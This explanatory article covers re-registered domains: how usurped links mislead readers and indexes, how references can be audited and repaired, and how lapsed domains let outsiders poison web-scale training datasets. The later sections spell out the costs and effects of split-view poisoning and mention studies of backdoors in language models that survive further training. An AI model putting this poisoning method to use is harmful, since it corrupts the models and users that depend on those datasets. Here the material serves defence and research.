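Honest buyers can also suffer from a domain's past. In 2013 the makers of the Christian film Unstoppable bought a domain to advertise it, presumably without knowing that a previous owner had used the domain for spam. Facebook's spam filter still treated the domain as the spammer's and blocked their links, and the producer and fans accused the company of censorship.

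For someone checking sources, the buyer's motives matter less than whether an old citation was meant for the previous owner. A vegan bakery that takes over a closed nursery's domain has done nothing wrong, but a council's link to the nursery is not evidence about the bakery's cakes.

### How much a topical break proves

Since topical breaks also have innocent causes, the chance that one indicates a change of hands depends on how common such changes are. Suppose a library's website links to 10,000 domains. All the percentages in this example are invented:

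- 5% of the domains have changed hands since the library linked to them.
- 70% of those show a topical break.
- 3% of the other domains show one too.

Then 500 domains have changed hands, and 350 of them show a topical break. Of the other 9,500, 285 show one. The librarian finds 635 topical breaks, and 350 of these, or about 55%, come from a change of hands. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

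P(changed hands | break) = (0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.035 / 0.0635 ≈ 0.55

A break raises the probability that a domain has changed hands from 5% to 55%. That is enough reason to look up the registration data but not to delete the link, because nearly half of the flagged domains still belong to their old holders.

The result depends heavily on the starting percentage. If only 1% of the domains had changed hands, a break would raise the probability to 19%. At 20%, it would be 85%. The starting percentage should be higher for organisations known to have closed than for those still operating, and higher for old domains. Lauinger and colleagues found in 2016 that about 20% of expired .com domains were re-registered within 300 days. Domains that had been registered for at least nine years were about three times as likely to be re-registered as those given up after the first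 year.

A second sign can help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that new name servers appear in 80% of domains that changed hands and 10% of the rest. If the two signs were independent, a domain with both would have a 91% chance of having changed hands. The real figure would be lower because the signs are not independent in practice. For example, a charity that hires a new web agency may get a new host, template and focus in the same month.

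The 150 domains that changed hands without changing subject are harder to find. The salt company's page would be one of them, because it is still about potassium and kidney disease. A check for changes of subject would miss the change of owner, and a reader might too, so the date comparison should come first.

### EchoLoc

Muzammil and colleagues applied a version of the date comparison to a very large number of domains using EchoLoc, a system they built with Infoblox and presented in February 2026. When a domain appears as newly registered in a frequently updated feed of registration records, EchoLoc searches older records for the same name and counts the domain as re-registered if it finds an earlier creation date. Most previous studies had looked for names that disappeared from a registry's daily list of active domains and then came back, but many country registries do not publish such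 lists.

EchoLoc then keeps a re-registered domain for examination if at least one Infoblox customer has looked it up in DNS since the re-registration and Infoblox's threat records do not already cover it. It downloads each domain's page and takes a screenshot. If there is no website yet, it tries again a week later. It groups pages that look alike, such as error messages and unfinished sites, then classifies one randomly chosen page from each group and applies the result to the rest. This cut the number of pages to classify by 55%, but a wrong result affects every page in the group.

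The classifier works in two steps. First, the language model GPT-4o receives the screenshot and the page's code. It returns a threat score and a confidence score, each from 0 to 10, together with a one-word category and a short explanation. A random forest, a statistical model that combines the results of many decision trees, then makes the final judgement. Its inputs are GPT-4o's output, a numerical summary of the screenshot, and 15 indicators from the page's code, such as hidden scripts and words like "casino" or "bitcoin". The researchers trained it with 2,000 re-registered domains that a security professional had sorted by hand, 26% of them as malicious. They also tested the inputs separately:

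| Inputs | Accuracy | Precision for malicious sites | Recall for malicious sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code and screenshot | 96.0% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o's assessment | 95.5% | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| All of them | 98.1% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With GPT-4o's assessment alone, the classifier missed few malicious sites, but 16% of the sites it flagged were not malicious. Adding the code and screenshot reduced that share to 5%.

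Muzammil and colleagues ran EchoLoc for 32 days, from 11 July to 12 August 2025:

| Stage | Domains |
|---|---|
| Registrations in the feed | 144.6 million |
| Re-registrations | 1.5 million |
| Re-registered domains that customers looked up | 66,000 |
| Malicious domains among these | 9,171 |

Infoblox's threat records already covered about 43,100 of the 66,000 domains, including about 5,330 malicious ones. EchoLoc found another 3,841 malicious domains among the remaining 22,900. Of these 3,841, 3,039 were gambling sites, 312 were adult sites and 308 were scams.

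Most of the 144.6 million records in the feed were probably not new names, although the paper's abstract calls them new domain registrations. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* (2025) counted 43.5 million new domains from April to September 2025, or roughly 7.6 million in 32 days. The 1.5 million re-registrations are about 1% of the records in the feed, but would be about 20% of new registrations by Spamhaus's count. Infoblox found nearly the same share of new registrations in the first half of 2026, when it counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic endings alone. The share was 24.5% for .com and almost 30% for .net.

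The 9,171 malicious domains make up 13.9% of those that customers looked up. That percentage does not apply to all 1.5 million domains, because EchoLoc never examined the roughly 96% that no customer looked up. Infoblox's customers are organisations, so domains that mainly attract people at home are likely to be missing. An answer engine usually fetches pages from its own company's servers, so a page could appear in thousands of AI answers without any Infoblox customer looking up its domain. The count of harmless sites is also uncertain. EchoLoc downloaded pages for only 88% of the domains it tried to examine, yet the published totals divide all 22,900 into malicious and benign, so the benign group seems to include domains with nothing on them.

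EchoLoc also does not measure false factual claims. GPT-4o judged whether a page might be a threat such as phishing or a scam, and nobody checked the pages' statements against reliable sources. The classifier treats blogs, educational sites and government sites as low-risk. The salt company's page has no casino, login form or suspicious script, so it would probably count as benign even though it contains dangerous advice for kidney patients. A gambling site, however, can count as malicious even if everything on it is true. The number of re-registered domains with false information could therefore be well above or below 9,171.

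### Earlier measurements

Most earlier studies counted registrations or known threats. Lauinger and colleagues found in 2017 that 10% of deleted .com domains were re-registered on the day they were deleted. Under .org, more than half of the same-day re-registrations happened within 30 seconds. Miramirkhani and colleagues followed 28 million deleted domains over nine months of 2017 and found that about 10% were re-registered, most of them on the first day. Speculators made 69% of the new registrations, and fewer than 11% of the re-registered domains later hosted ordinary web content. The number of re-registrations is therefore a poor guide to how many new pages an answer engine could cite.

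Domains with a malicious past were twice as likely as others to be taken over by a new holder in the 2017 data. Lever and colleagues had instead counted domains that expired first and appeared on a public blacklist later. They found 784 between 2009 and 2012 and more than 9,000 in 2014 alone, though some of that growth may reflect more thorough blacklists. The blacklisting came an average of 692 days after expiry, so a clean record shortly after a domain changes hands is weak evidence that the new holder is honest.

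TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that a single group, which Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, controls more than 10,000 domains.

For *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022), Miramirkhani and colleagues re-registered 201 domains in 2019 for a total of $1,464.64, set up a server for each and recorded the requests they received. The domains had once been busy, but the drop-catching companies had shown no interest in them. Between 1 August and 1 December 2019, the servers received 650.7 million requests from 5.5 million IP addresses.

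Much of that traffic was unrelated to the domains' past and came from automated programs that constantly scan the internet and contact any server they find. To identify these scanners, So and colleagues ran 52 other servers without domain names. Any visitor that also contacted one of these was a scanner, since no old link or bookmark could have led there. The researchers also placed invisible links on their pages, which only programs follow. A request for a page that had existed on the old site, however, was a sign of residual trust.

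For more than 95% of the domains, over 95% of the visiting addresses belonged to bots. Only about 14 of the domains (7%) received more than 1% of their visitors through residual trust. But a few of these had so many visitors that at least half of all the addresses that sent web requests belonged to visitors unaware that the domain had changed hands. One domain had served a program that records how students use university computer labs. It received 144 million requests, and 87% of its visitors showed signs of residual trust. Another had helped file-sharing programs find each other and received requests from 2.5 million addresses.

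Most visitors to these large domains were programs with a stored address, and many kept coming at the same rate for all four months. At a former sports news site, traffic fell away in less than a month. So and colleagues concluded that residual trust may fade, but that nobody can rely on it fading. Their results are less informative about sites like the kidney charity's, because they left out the domains that drop-catching companies wanted, and those companies often look for an established website. They also counted visits, which can stop long before other sites remove their links.

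## Repairing references that lead to lapsed domains

The hospital page that links to the Northmoor Kidney Trust has not changed since May 2016, but since spring 2026 its link has opened the salt company's page. The reference became false because the hospital had stored only an address.

### Dead, drifted and usurped links

| Failure | What the visitor gets | Who holds the domain | In the kidney example |
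|---|---|---|---|
| Dead link | An error, or no reply | The old holder, or nobody | The charity closes and its site goes offline |
| Drifted page | A changed page | The old holder | The charity rewrites its page and drops the warning about salt substitutes |
| Usurped link | Unrelated or deceptive content | A new holder | The salt company puts up its own page |

A dead link can become a usurped one, as the hospital's did after about four years. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010) gives the example of a 2006 hypertext conference whose address later carried unrelated content.

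Researchers usually sort link failures into two groups. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) defines link rot as an address that no longer resolves, and content drift as an address that now leads to different content. A usurped link falls into the second group, together with links to pages that their owners have merely updated.

Link-checking software relies mainly on the status code, a number that a web server sends with each reply. The code 404 means that the server could not find the page, and 200 means that it returned a page as expected. A usurped page normally returns 200, as the original did, and so does a "soft 404", an error page that the server wrongly labels as a normal one.

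### What studies of link decay count

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2024) tested nearly a million pages that the web archive Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 25% of them were inaccessible, including 38% of those from 2013. Most of the inaccessible pages had disappeared from sites that still worked, but for 9% of the sample the whole domain had stopped working. Strangers may be able to register some of those domains. In a separate sample of 50,000 English Wikipedia articles, 11% of just over a million reference links were dead.

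Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as inaccessible only if it returned one of nine error codes or no valid code. They did not study changed content, so a charity's page that had become a casino guide would count as accessible.

Scholarly papers have similar problems. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) summarises three studies:

- In 2014, Klein and colleagues found that one fifth of web references in science, technology and medicine no longer worked as intended.
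- In 2016, Jones and colleagues found that more than 75% of references led to content that had changed since the citation.
- In 2017, Massicotte and Botter found that 23% of the links in a university's doctoral theses were dead and about 50% had drifted.

Many of the changed pages may still support the sentence that cites them, so the drift figures overstate the number of false references. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found that about 15% of links to data and methods in research papers from 2011 failed, compared with fewer than 5% in papers from 2021. The study identified failed links using only status codes and connection errors.

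The best evidence on how much an automated check misses comes from a study of links in US Supreme Court opinions. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, tested 555 of these links in June 2013. Of these, 202 returned an error or no reply. The other 353 returned a 200 code, so research assistants opened each page and compared it with the footnote. They found that 277 still showed the cited material. The remaining 76 included 32 redirects to other pages, 29 disguised error pages and 5 pages with updated content. In total, 278 links had failed, and a status check alone would have missed more than a quarter of them.

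In an earlier study, Liebler and Liebert found that 29% of the Court's links had failed, counting only error pages as failures. Their links also came from a slightly earlier period, and some links may have died between the two studies.

Zittrain and colleagues also report that more than 70% of the links in three Harvard law journals no longer led to the cited material. That figure is probably too high. They sampled links for hand-checking separately for each status code, so error pages made up a larger share of the sample than of all links. Depending on the journal, 60% to 67% of links returned a normal page, and 64% to 68% of the normal pages they checked still showed the cited material. Multiplying these rates gives 38% to 45% of links that still worked and about 55% to 62% that had failed.

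These studies would treat a usurped page differently:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Does a usurped page count as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Error codes and missing servers | No |
| *The Rise of Open Science* | Status codes and connection errors | No |
| Liebler and Liebert | Error pages | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Changes since the citation | Yes, mixed with other changes |
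| Zittrain and colleagues | Status codes, then the pages themselves | Yes, mixed with other changes |

None of them gives a separate figure for takeovers.

### A stranger's page in a Supreme Court footnote

In 2011, Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito cited a page at ssnat.com in his opinion in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a case about violent video games. By September 2013, the address showed a message congratulating readers on not having cited it in the Supreme Court Reporter. *Snarky error message comments on the transience of linked information* (2013) reproduces the text, which names Alito and suggests that somebody bought the domain to make a point about how quickly linked information disappears. Such a buyer could have acquired the domain after it lapsed or through a private sale, and only old registration data could show which.

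That message at least made it clear to readers that the source had gone. Magic Pages' *Writing that lasts ten years* reports that by 2026 it had been replaced by an argument about the size of the Supreme Court. The page is headed "404 Error – File Not Found", but it loads normally and a link checker finds nothing wrong. A reader who arrives from the opinion could easily mistake the argument for something Alito had cited.

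### How Wikipedia repairs usurped links

Wikipedia's editors write most web references in a citation template, a form with named fields. To repair the reference to the kidney charity, an editor would change three of them:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| url | northmoorkidney.example/potassium | The same |
| archive-url | Empty | Address of a snapshot of the charity's page |
| archive-date | Empty | Date of that snapshot |
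| url-status | live | usurped |

If the editor sets the status to "dead", the article links to both the snapshot and the original address. With "usurped", the article links only to the snapshot. The old address stays in the article's source text, however, where a program that extracts addresses can still collect it.

For references without a template, editors put the archived link inside a separate "usurped" tag, which about 8,200 pages use. The tag stops automated tools from rebuilding the link to the original address. If no archived copy exists, editors delete the address. They keep the rest of the citation only if readers can verify it another way, such as by finding a printed article.

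Two bots make many of these repairs in bulk. InternetArchiveBot keeps a database of addresses, and changes to the database reach more than 300 wikis. WaybackMedic works only on the English Wikipedia. In one run in early 2025, it checked 316,776 pages with links that editors or bots had marked as dead and added 54,626 archive addresses, according to Wikipedia's URL change requests.

Gambling takeovers are common enough that Wikipedia's editors process them in batches called JUDI, after the Indonesian word for gambling. *Link rot/URL change requests/Archives/2024/November* (2024), part of the same log, covers the nineteenth batch, which included one domain with links on 655 pages, another with links on 262, and a third that used to host photographs of European fish. A tool called Citation bot had also changed the titles of references to the first domain, and automatic edits like these can remove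 the best clue to what the author originally cited.

The total number of usurped links on Wikipedia is unknown. *Expired domains in the most popular Wikipedia articles* (2021) counted about 4,100 expired domains among the references of popular English articles, but these domains had no holder and had not yet been taken over.

The bots miss several kinds of failure:

- **Usurped pages that load normally.** Editors often have to notice the new content and report the domain.
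- **Soft 404s.** WaybackMedic added 37 archive addresses for a football club's old domain. Its operator then realised that the club's error pages returned a 200 code, and a second run added 94 more.
- **Sites that block bots.** InternetArchiveBot treated working pages of Finlex, a Finnish legal database, as dead. The site had introduced a test for human visitors in January 2024, and it was still in place that December.
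- **Organisations that have moved.** A Canadian sports hall of fame was on the gambling list, but its pages were available at a new domain. A bot repaired 85 articles, and an editor corrected the 18 that it could not.

A dead link that starts working again also needs attention. Nyayachavadi, Zhu and Madhyastha (2022) found in *Characterizing “Permanently Dead” Links* that many links with that label on Wikipedia now work. Some sites do come back, but a link would also work again if the domain's new holder put up a page there, and a bot that tests only the status code could mark that link as live.

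Repairing a reference with an archived copy also requires a trustworthy archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia's editors decided to stop using archive.today, which had almost 700,000 links on the English Wikipedia. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how the archive's operator had used visitors' browsers to flood a small blog with requests. Editors then found that some snapshots no longer matched the original pages, because the operator had replaced one of his own aliases with the name of the blog's owner. Important references are worth checking against snapshots from two unrelated archives.

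Many pages have no snapshot. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reports that the Wayback Machine has rescued about 15% of the dead pages in its analysis of Pew's findings. References in journals may be recoverable more often. *Is This a Good Title?* cites a study of leading journals in which researchers recovered about half of the inactive references by searching the archive by hand.

### Journals whose domains lapsed

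A link in an academic index can mislead people checking a source if somebody else has taken over the domain. *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (Abalkina, 2023) describes how this happened with the *Russian Law Journal*. The journal stopped publishing in 2021, its domain expired at the end of 2022, and by January 2023 somebody had set up an imitation there. Authors often use index links to check whether a journal is genuine, but the link in Clarivate's Master Journal List still pointed to this address and led them to the imitation.

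Clarivate's Web of Science listed 59 papers from the journal for 2022 and 2023. Since the real journal had already stopped publishing, all 59 may have come from the hijackers who imitated it. Correcting the journal's address would not remove them from the index.

Active journals can lose an old domain too. *Linguistica Antverpiensia* extended its title and moved to a new domain, and in 2021 fraudulent publishers re-registered the old one. According to Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board*, the index Scopus kept listing the hijacked version after it was discovered.

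*Hijacked journals* (The Publication Plan, 2024) reports that Elsevier, which owns Scopus, had removed 13 links to hijacked journals before it decided in December 2023 to remove all journal homepage links. Scopus therefore no longer sends readers to hijacked homepages, but readers now have to find the real ones themselves. Abalkina warned that hijacked journals could still get their papers into the databases.

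The Retraction Watch Hijacked Journal Checker (2025) has 400 entries. Not all of them involve lapsed domains, because hijackers also copy journals at lookalike addresses, hack real websites and target journals that exist only in print.

### Auditing a list of references

An auditor can check a list of references in five steps:

1. Extract each address, along with the sentence it supports and the date when the author added it. Group the addresses by domain, so that one look at the registration data covers every reference to that domain.
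2. Request each address and record the status code and the final address after any redirects. A redirect is not a failure in itself, since Chapekis and colleagues found that 32% of links on news sites redirected. Open pages that block automated requests in a browser.
3. Compare each domain's creation date with the date of the citation.
4. Compare the current page with the snapshot closest to the citation date. The latest snapshot may show the new holder's page or an error. Nyayachavadi and colleagues found that many addresses entered an archive only after they had stopped working.
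5. Replace the reference or flag it for the author.

Suppose the hospital also published a handbook for kidney patients in May 2016, with 200 web references on 140 domains. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the second step, 148 addresses return a page, 30 return an error, 12 give no reply and 10 block the program. The auditor opens those 10 in a browser and finds that 9 work. That leaves 157 pages to examine and 43 dead links.

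The date comparison flags five references. Four lead to usurped domains, including the one to the salt company's page. The fifth leads to the site of a patients' association, and the auditor confirms by phone that the association lost its domain and later registered it again.

The auditor then compares all 157 pages with their snapshots. A program can list the pages that share the fewest words with their snapshots first, but somebody still has to read the rest, because the salt company's page shares many words with the charity's. The auditor finds one more usurped link, on a domain that kept its old creation date through an expiry auction, as well as seven disguised error pages and twelve pages that have changed too much to support the handbook. Two more pages have no snapshot, so the auditor cannot tell what they used to show.

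| Result | References | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Still supports the handbook | 131 | Keep the link and save a snapshot |
| Drifted | 12 | Link to the 2016 snapshot and check why the page changed |
| Dead | 50 | Use the organisation's new address for 14 and a snapshot for 21; find another source for 15 or remove the claim |
| Usurped | 5 | Remove the live link; use a snapshot for 4 and another source for 1 |
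| Unclear | 2 | Flag for the author |

An ordinary link checker would have reported 52 problems, of which 43 were real. It would have missed the twelve drifted pages, the seven disguised errors and all five usurped links.

The usurped links are the first to repair, since they may already be misleading patients. Adding a snapshot next to a usurped link is not enough, because readers and answer engines can still follow the live link and search engines can still count it. Dead links to domains that nobody holds come next. They do little harm today, but someone could register those domains at any time.

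A snapshot shows what the handbook's author read in 2016, which may no longer be sound medical advice. A clinician should check the drifted pages in particular, because the organisation may have changed its page to correct a mistake.

The hospital can save copies of the pages its working references link to now, before the domains lapse. When an author adds a citation, Perma.cc, a service from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, stores a copy of the page and gives the author a permanent link to it. Zittrain and colleagues proposed spreading the copies among many libraries so that the links would not depend on a single organisation.

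## Securing stored lists of web addresses

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, lists more than five billion web addresses, too many to check by hand. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from those addresses. LAION (2024), the German non-profit that compiled the list, says that it has never distributed the pictures itself. If a domain on the list has changed hands, the new holder controls which pictures are downloaded from it.

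### Why curators share addresses instead of files

Curators distribute image datasets such as LAION-5B as lists of web addresses partly because the images take up so much space. LAION-5B's files would fill several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy law are another reason, since a curator who hands out copies of other people's pictures may be liable for them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. A LAION author replied that the website with the image was responsible, because the curators did not host any images.

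Hong and colleagues also describe how curators built CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned pictures, in 2023. The curators took addresses and captions from Common Crawl, downloaded the pictures and ran filters to remove obscene material. They marked the faces so users could blur them. Then they published a table of addresses, captions and details such as image size, with a program that fetches each picture from its address.

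The filters checked the pictures that the curators saw, but a user gets whatever the same addresses serve months or years later. Suppose one entry pairs a picture on a kidney charity's website, northmoorkidney.example/banana.jpg, with the caption "a banana, which is high in potassium". After the charity's domain changes hands, the entry stays the same, but the file could show anything. A deliberate change of this kind is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different content for the same entry.

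### The attack that Carlini and colleagues studied

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of ten such lists an outsider could control through lapsed domains. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money, no great skill and no inside knowledge. The attacker can read the published list and control what a few of its addresses serve, but cannot edit captions or add entries. They also assume that the curators and the makers of download programs are honest. The attack works only if users do not compare the files they download with the originals. Carlini and colleagues left out hacked websites and intercepted traffic, which could have the same result without a lapsed domain.

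Three of the ten lists contain photographs of faces with people's names, and the other seven contain pictures with captions. The researchers looked up every domain in DNS from two data centres in May 2022 and again that August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. Some of these domains probably still had a holder, since a registered domain can drop out of DNS. The researchers therefore also calculated a narrower figure, which covers only domains that a registrar offered for sale and that an attacker could afford with a budget of $1,000:

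| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Within a $1,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
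| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | At least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | At least 0.02% |

Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M came out on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought within the $1,000 budget. Its curators had spent almost a year collecting it, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse.

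A domain's new owner can affect only people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so the researchers also measured how many people still did. They registered six lapsed domains from each list and logged the requests for a year from August 2022, answering every image request with an error. About 15 million requests arrived per month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's web addresses on the six domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for that dataset. Fewer than 3% of the IP addresses that requested CC-3M images met both conditions.

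By this count, people downloaded the ten datasets more than 800 times in six months. The monthly minimum ranged from 2 for LAION-1B-nolang to 29 for CC-3M. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count leaves out laboratories that spread a download over several IP addresses and people who fetched only part of a list.

### What 60 dollars would have bought

Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M. The dataset has about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, so the calculation is:

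400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 pairs

$60 / 40,000 = $0.0015 per pair

That is about a seventh of a cent per picture. The estimate uses July 2023 registration prices, and the attacker would have to pay again each year to keep serving altered pictures to new users.

The $60 covers the cheapest pictures, whatever their captions. An attacker who needs captions about one subject has fewer domains to choose from. When the researchers tested the effect on a model, they allowed themselves $1,000 worth of domains for each of two kinds of attack.

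### The effect on a trained model

The test used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with text. It turns each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for paired pictures and captions more similar. If one photograph of a dog appears with 1,000 captions that mention apples, the model learns to give that photograph numbers close to those for the word "apple".

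Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M, so nobody else received the changed pictures. For the first attack, they chose ten words and, for each word, replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions contained it with a single unrelated picture. The trained model then gave 60% of the ten pictures the intended wrong label. For the second attack, they put ten harmless pictures in place of images with captions marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then classified 90% of the harmless pictures as unsafe.

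A thousand pictures are about 0.00025% of the dataset (misprinted as 0.000025% in an appendix to the study) and one fortieth of the 40,000 that $60 would have covered. But the researchers combined all twenty attacks in one training run to save money, so the model was trained on up to 20,000 altered pictures, or 0.005% of the data. The success rates are also rough: with six successes in ten attempts, the true rate could be from about 26% to 88%.

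Later work also suggests that a small amount of poisoned text can be enough to change a language model's behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that poisoning models with 13 billion parameters took nearly the same number of documents as poisoning models with 600 million, although the larger models trained on 20 times as much clean data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which one hidden behaviour survived later training when 0.001% of the original data was poisoned. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one such behaviour appeared in 1.1% of tests of a model with 4 billion parameters before further training and 16.2% after it. None of this work shows that anyone has used lapsed domains to plant such text.

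### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners since each dataset's release and now served different pictures.

For CC-3M, the researchers had the original files to compare against. Among domains with more than ten images, a visual comparison found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact file comparison flagged two more, but both still belonged to the same owners, who had temporarily let the DNS records lapse and had saved the images in a new format.

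LAION-400M was harder to check. By August 2022, nine months after the researchers' baseline version, 183 million of its roughly 408 million images differed from the originals by a strict measure of similarity. The changed images were spread over 4.2 million domains. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports no evidence of a real attack, but its search could have missed one. The search relied on registration dates, which often stay the same when a domain passes through an expiry auction. In LAION-400M it covered around one in a thousand of the domains with changed images, and in CC-3M it skipped domains with ten images or fewer. It did not cover the paper's other eight datasets or anything since August 2022.

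### How a content hash detects a changed file

A content hash lets a user check that a file is the one the curator saw. SHA-256, the usual function for this, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

The check has five steps:

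1. The curator downloads the file and calculates its hash.
2. The curator publishes the hash next to the address and caption.
3. A user later downloads the file from the address.
4. The user's program calculates the hash of what arrived.
5. If the two hashes differ, the program discards the file.

The salt company could serve any picture at /banana.jpg on the kidney charity's old domain, but only the charity's original file would pass. The check does not use registration data, so it works equally well for domains that kept their creation date through an expiry auction.

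The curator has to calculate the hash before the domain changes hands. Otherwise the hash will match the new holder's file. Some existing lists may have this problem. Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download, and any picture that had changed before then would pass the check. A matching hash also doesn't show that the original file was accurate or harmless.

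Hashes protect a dataset only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had published hashes years before the study, but neither provided an official download program. The researchers found that, for each dataset, only one of the six most popular unofficial programs could verify the hashes. LAION-5B had hashes of its addresses and captions, but these stay the same when the picture at an address changes, so they offer no protection against replaced pictures.

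### When harmless changes break the match

Websites often resize pictures, compress them again or replace them with sharper versions. Each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M files from 2018 with a new download in 2023:

| CC-3M images | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
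| Online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A user who kept only pictures with matching hashes in 2023 would have thrown away 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Nearly all of these pictures had probably changed for harmless reasons, since the search for attacks found so little in the same dataset.

A perceptual hash, which COYO-700M includes for each image, describes what a picture looks like, so a resized copy still matches. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to such hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

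Loose matching is even less suitable for text. If the new holder deletes "not" from the sentence "Many salt substitutes are not safe for people with kidney disease", the advice is reversed, but ten of the eleven words still match.

The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new flaw in security methods. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks, and that maintainers had reason to leave them optional, since many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. The defence is old and works, but a laboratory that applies it strictly may lose most of its data.

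### What dataset maintainers have adopted

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six lists now come with SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an opt-in verification feature to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Only some newer datasets include hashes. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, which has a SHA-256 hash for each image, and describes the hashes as a safeguard against data poisoning. But Carlini and colleagues list three datasets released without hashes after they first published their warning: MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC.

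The hashes also helped LAION remove links to illegal images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset. It had calculated the hashes in early 2023 because of the poisoning study, and it now compared them with lists from child protection organisations. This allowed it to remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. The revised list from August 2024 has 5.5 billion entries and, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, contains a hash and an address for each image. LAION notes that comparing the hashes keeps unchecked images out of any dataset built from the list.

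The US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain warn of split-view poisoning in *AI Data Security* (2025). The guidance tells curators to publish a hash for every file, download the files again from time to time, and remove or review any that have changed. It tells users to discard files that fail the hash check. The guidance is advisory, and it does not say how users should replace the many harmless files they would lose.

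People still use address lists on a large scale. Hong and colleagues report that users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. These are downloads of the lists, so they can't be compared with the 800 image downloads in the earlier study. When Hong and colleagues tried to fetch a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool images in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed. About a fifth of those links failed because of missing access permissions. Some of the rest may point to domains that nobody holds and that a stranger could register.

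The newest large list is much less exposed to lapsed domains. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) presents 1.3 billion video addresses, all on YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion, whose owners are unlikely to let the domains lapse. Videos still disappear, and only about 60% of the attempted downloads worked. But the project also kept 80 million videos, and LAION's *Dataset Versions* offers collections of stored media alongside the lists of addresses. Researchers who use the stored media get the files that the curators worked with and do not have to trust the addresses.

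### Stored, refreshed and live pages

Carlini and colleagues studied training data, but an answer engine can also depend on old addresses. How much a change of hands matters depends on when the system downloads the text. The following comparison is based on how each design works, not on measurements of real answer engines:

| Design | What the model reads | When the new holder's text can appear | Can a content hash help? |
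|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Text from the day of copying | Never, if the copy is older than the change of hands | Yes, to show that nobody has altered the copy |
| Index refreshed from old addresses | Text from the latest download | At the next refresh | Yes, if somebody approved an earlier version |
| Page fetched live | Text at the time of the question | As soon as the new page is online | Only if the system has an approved version to compare |

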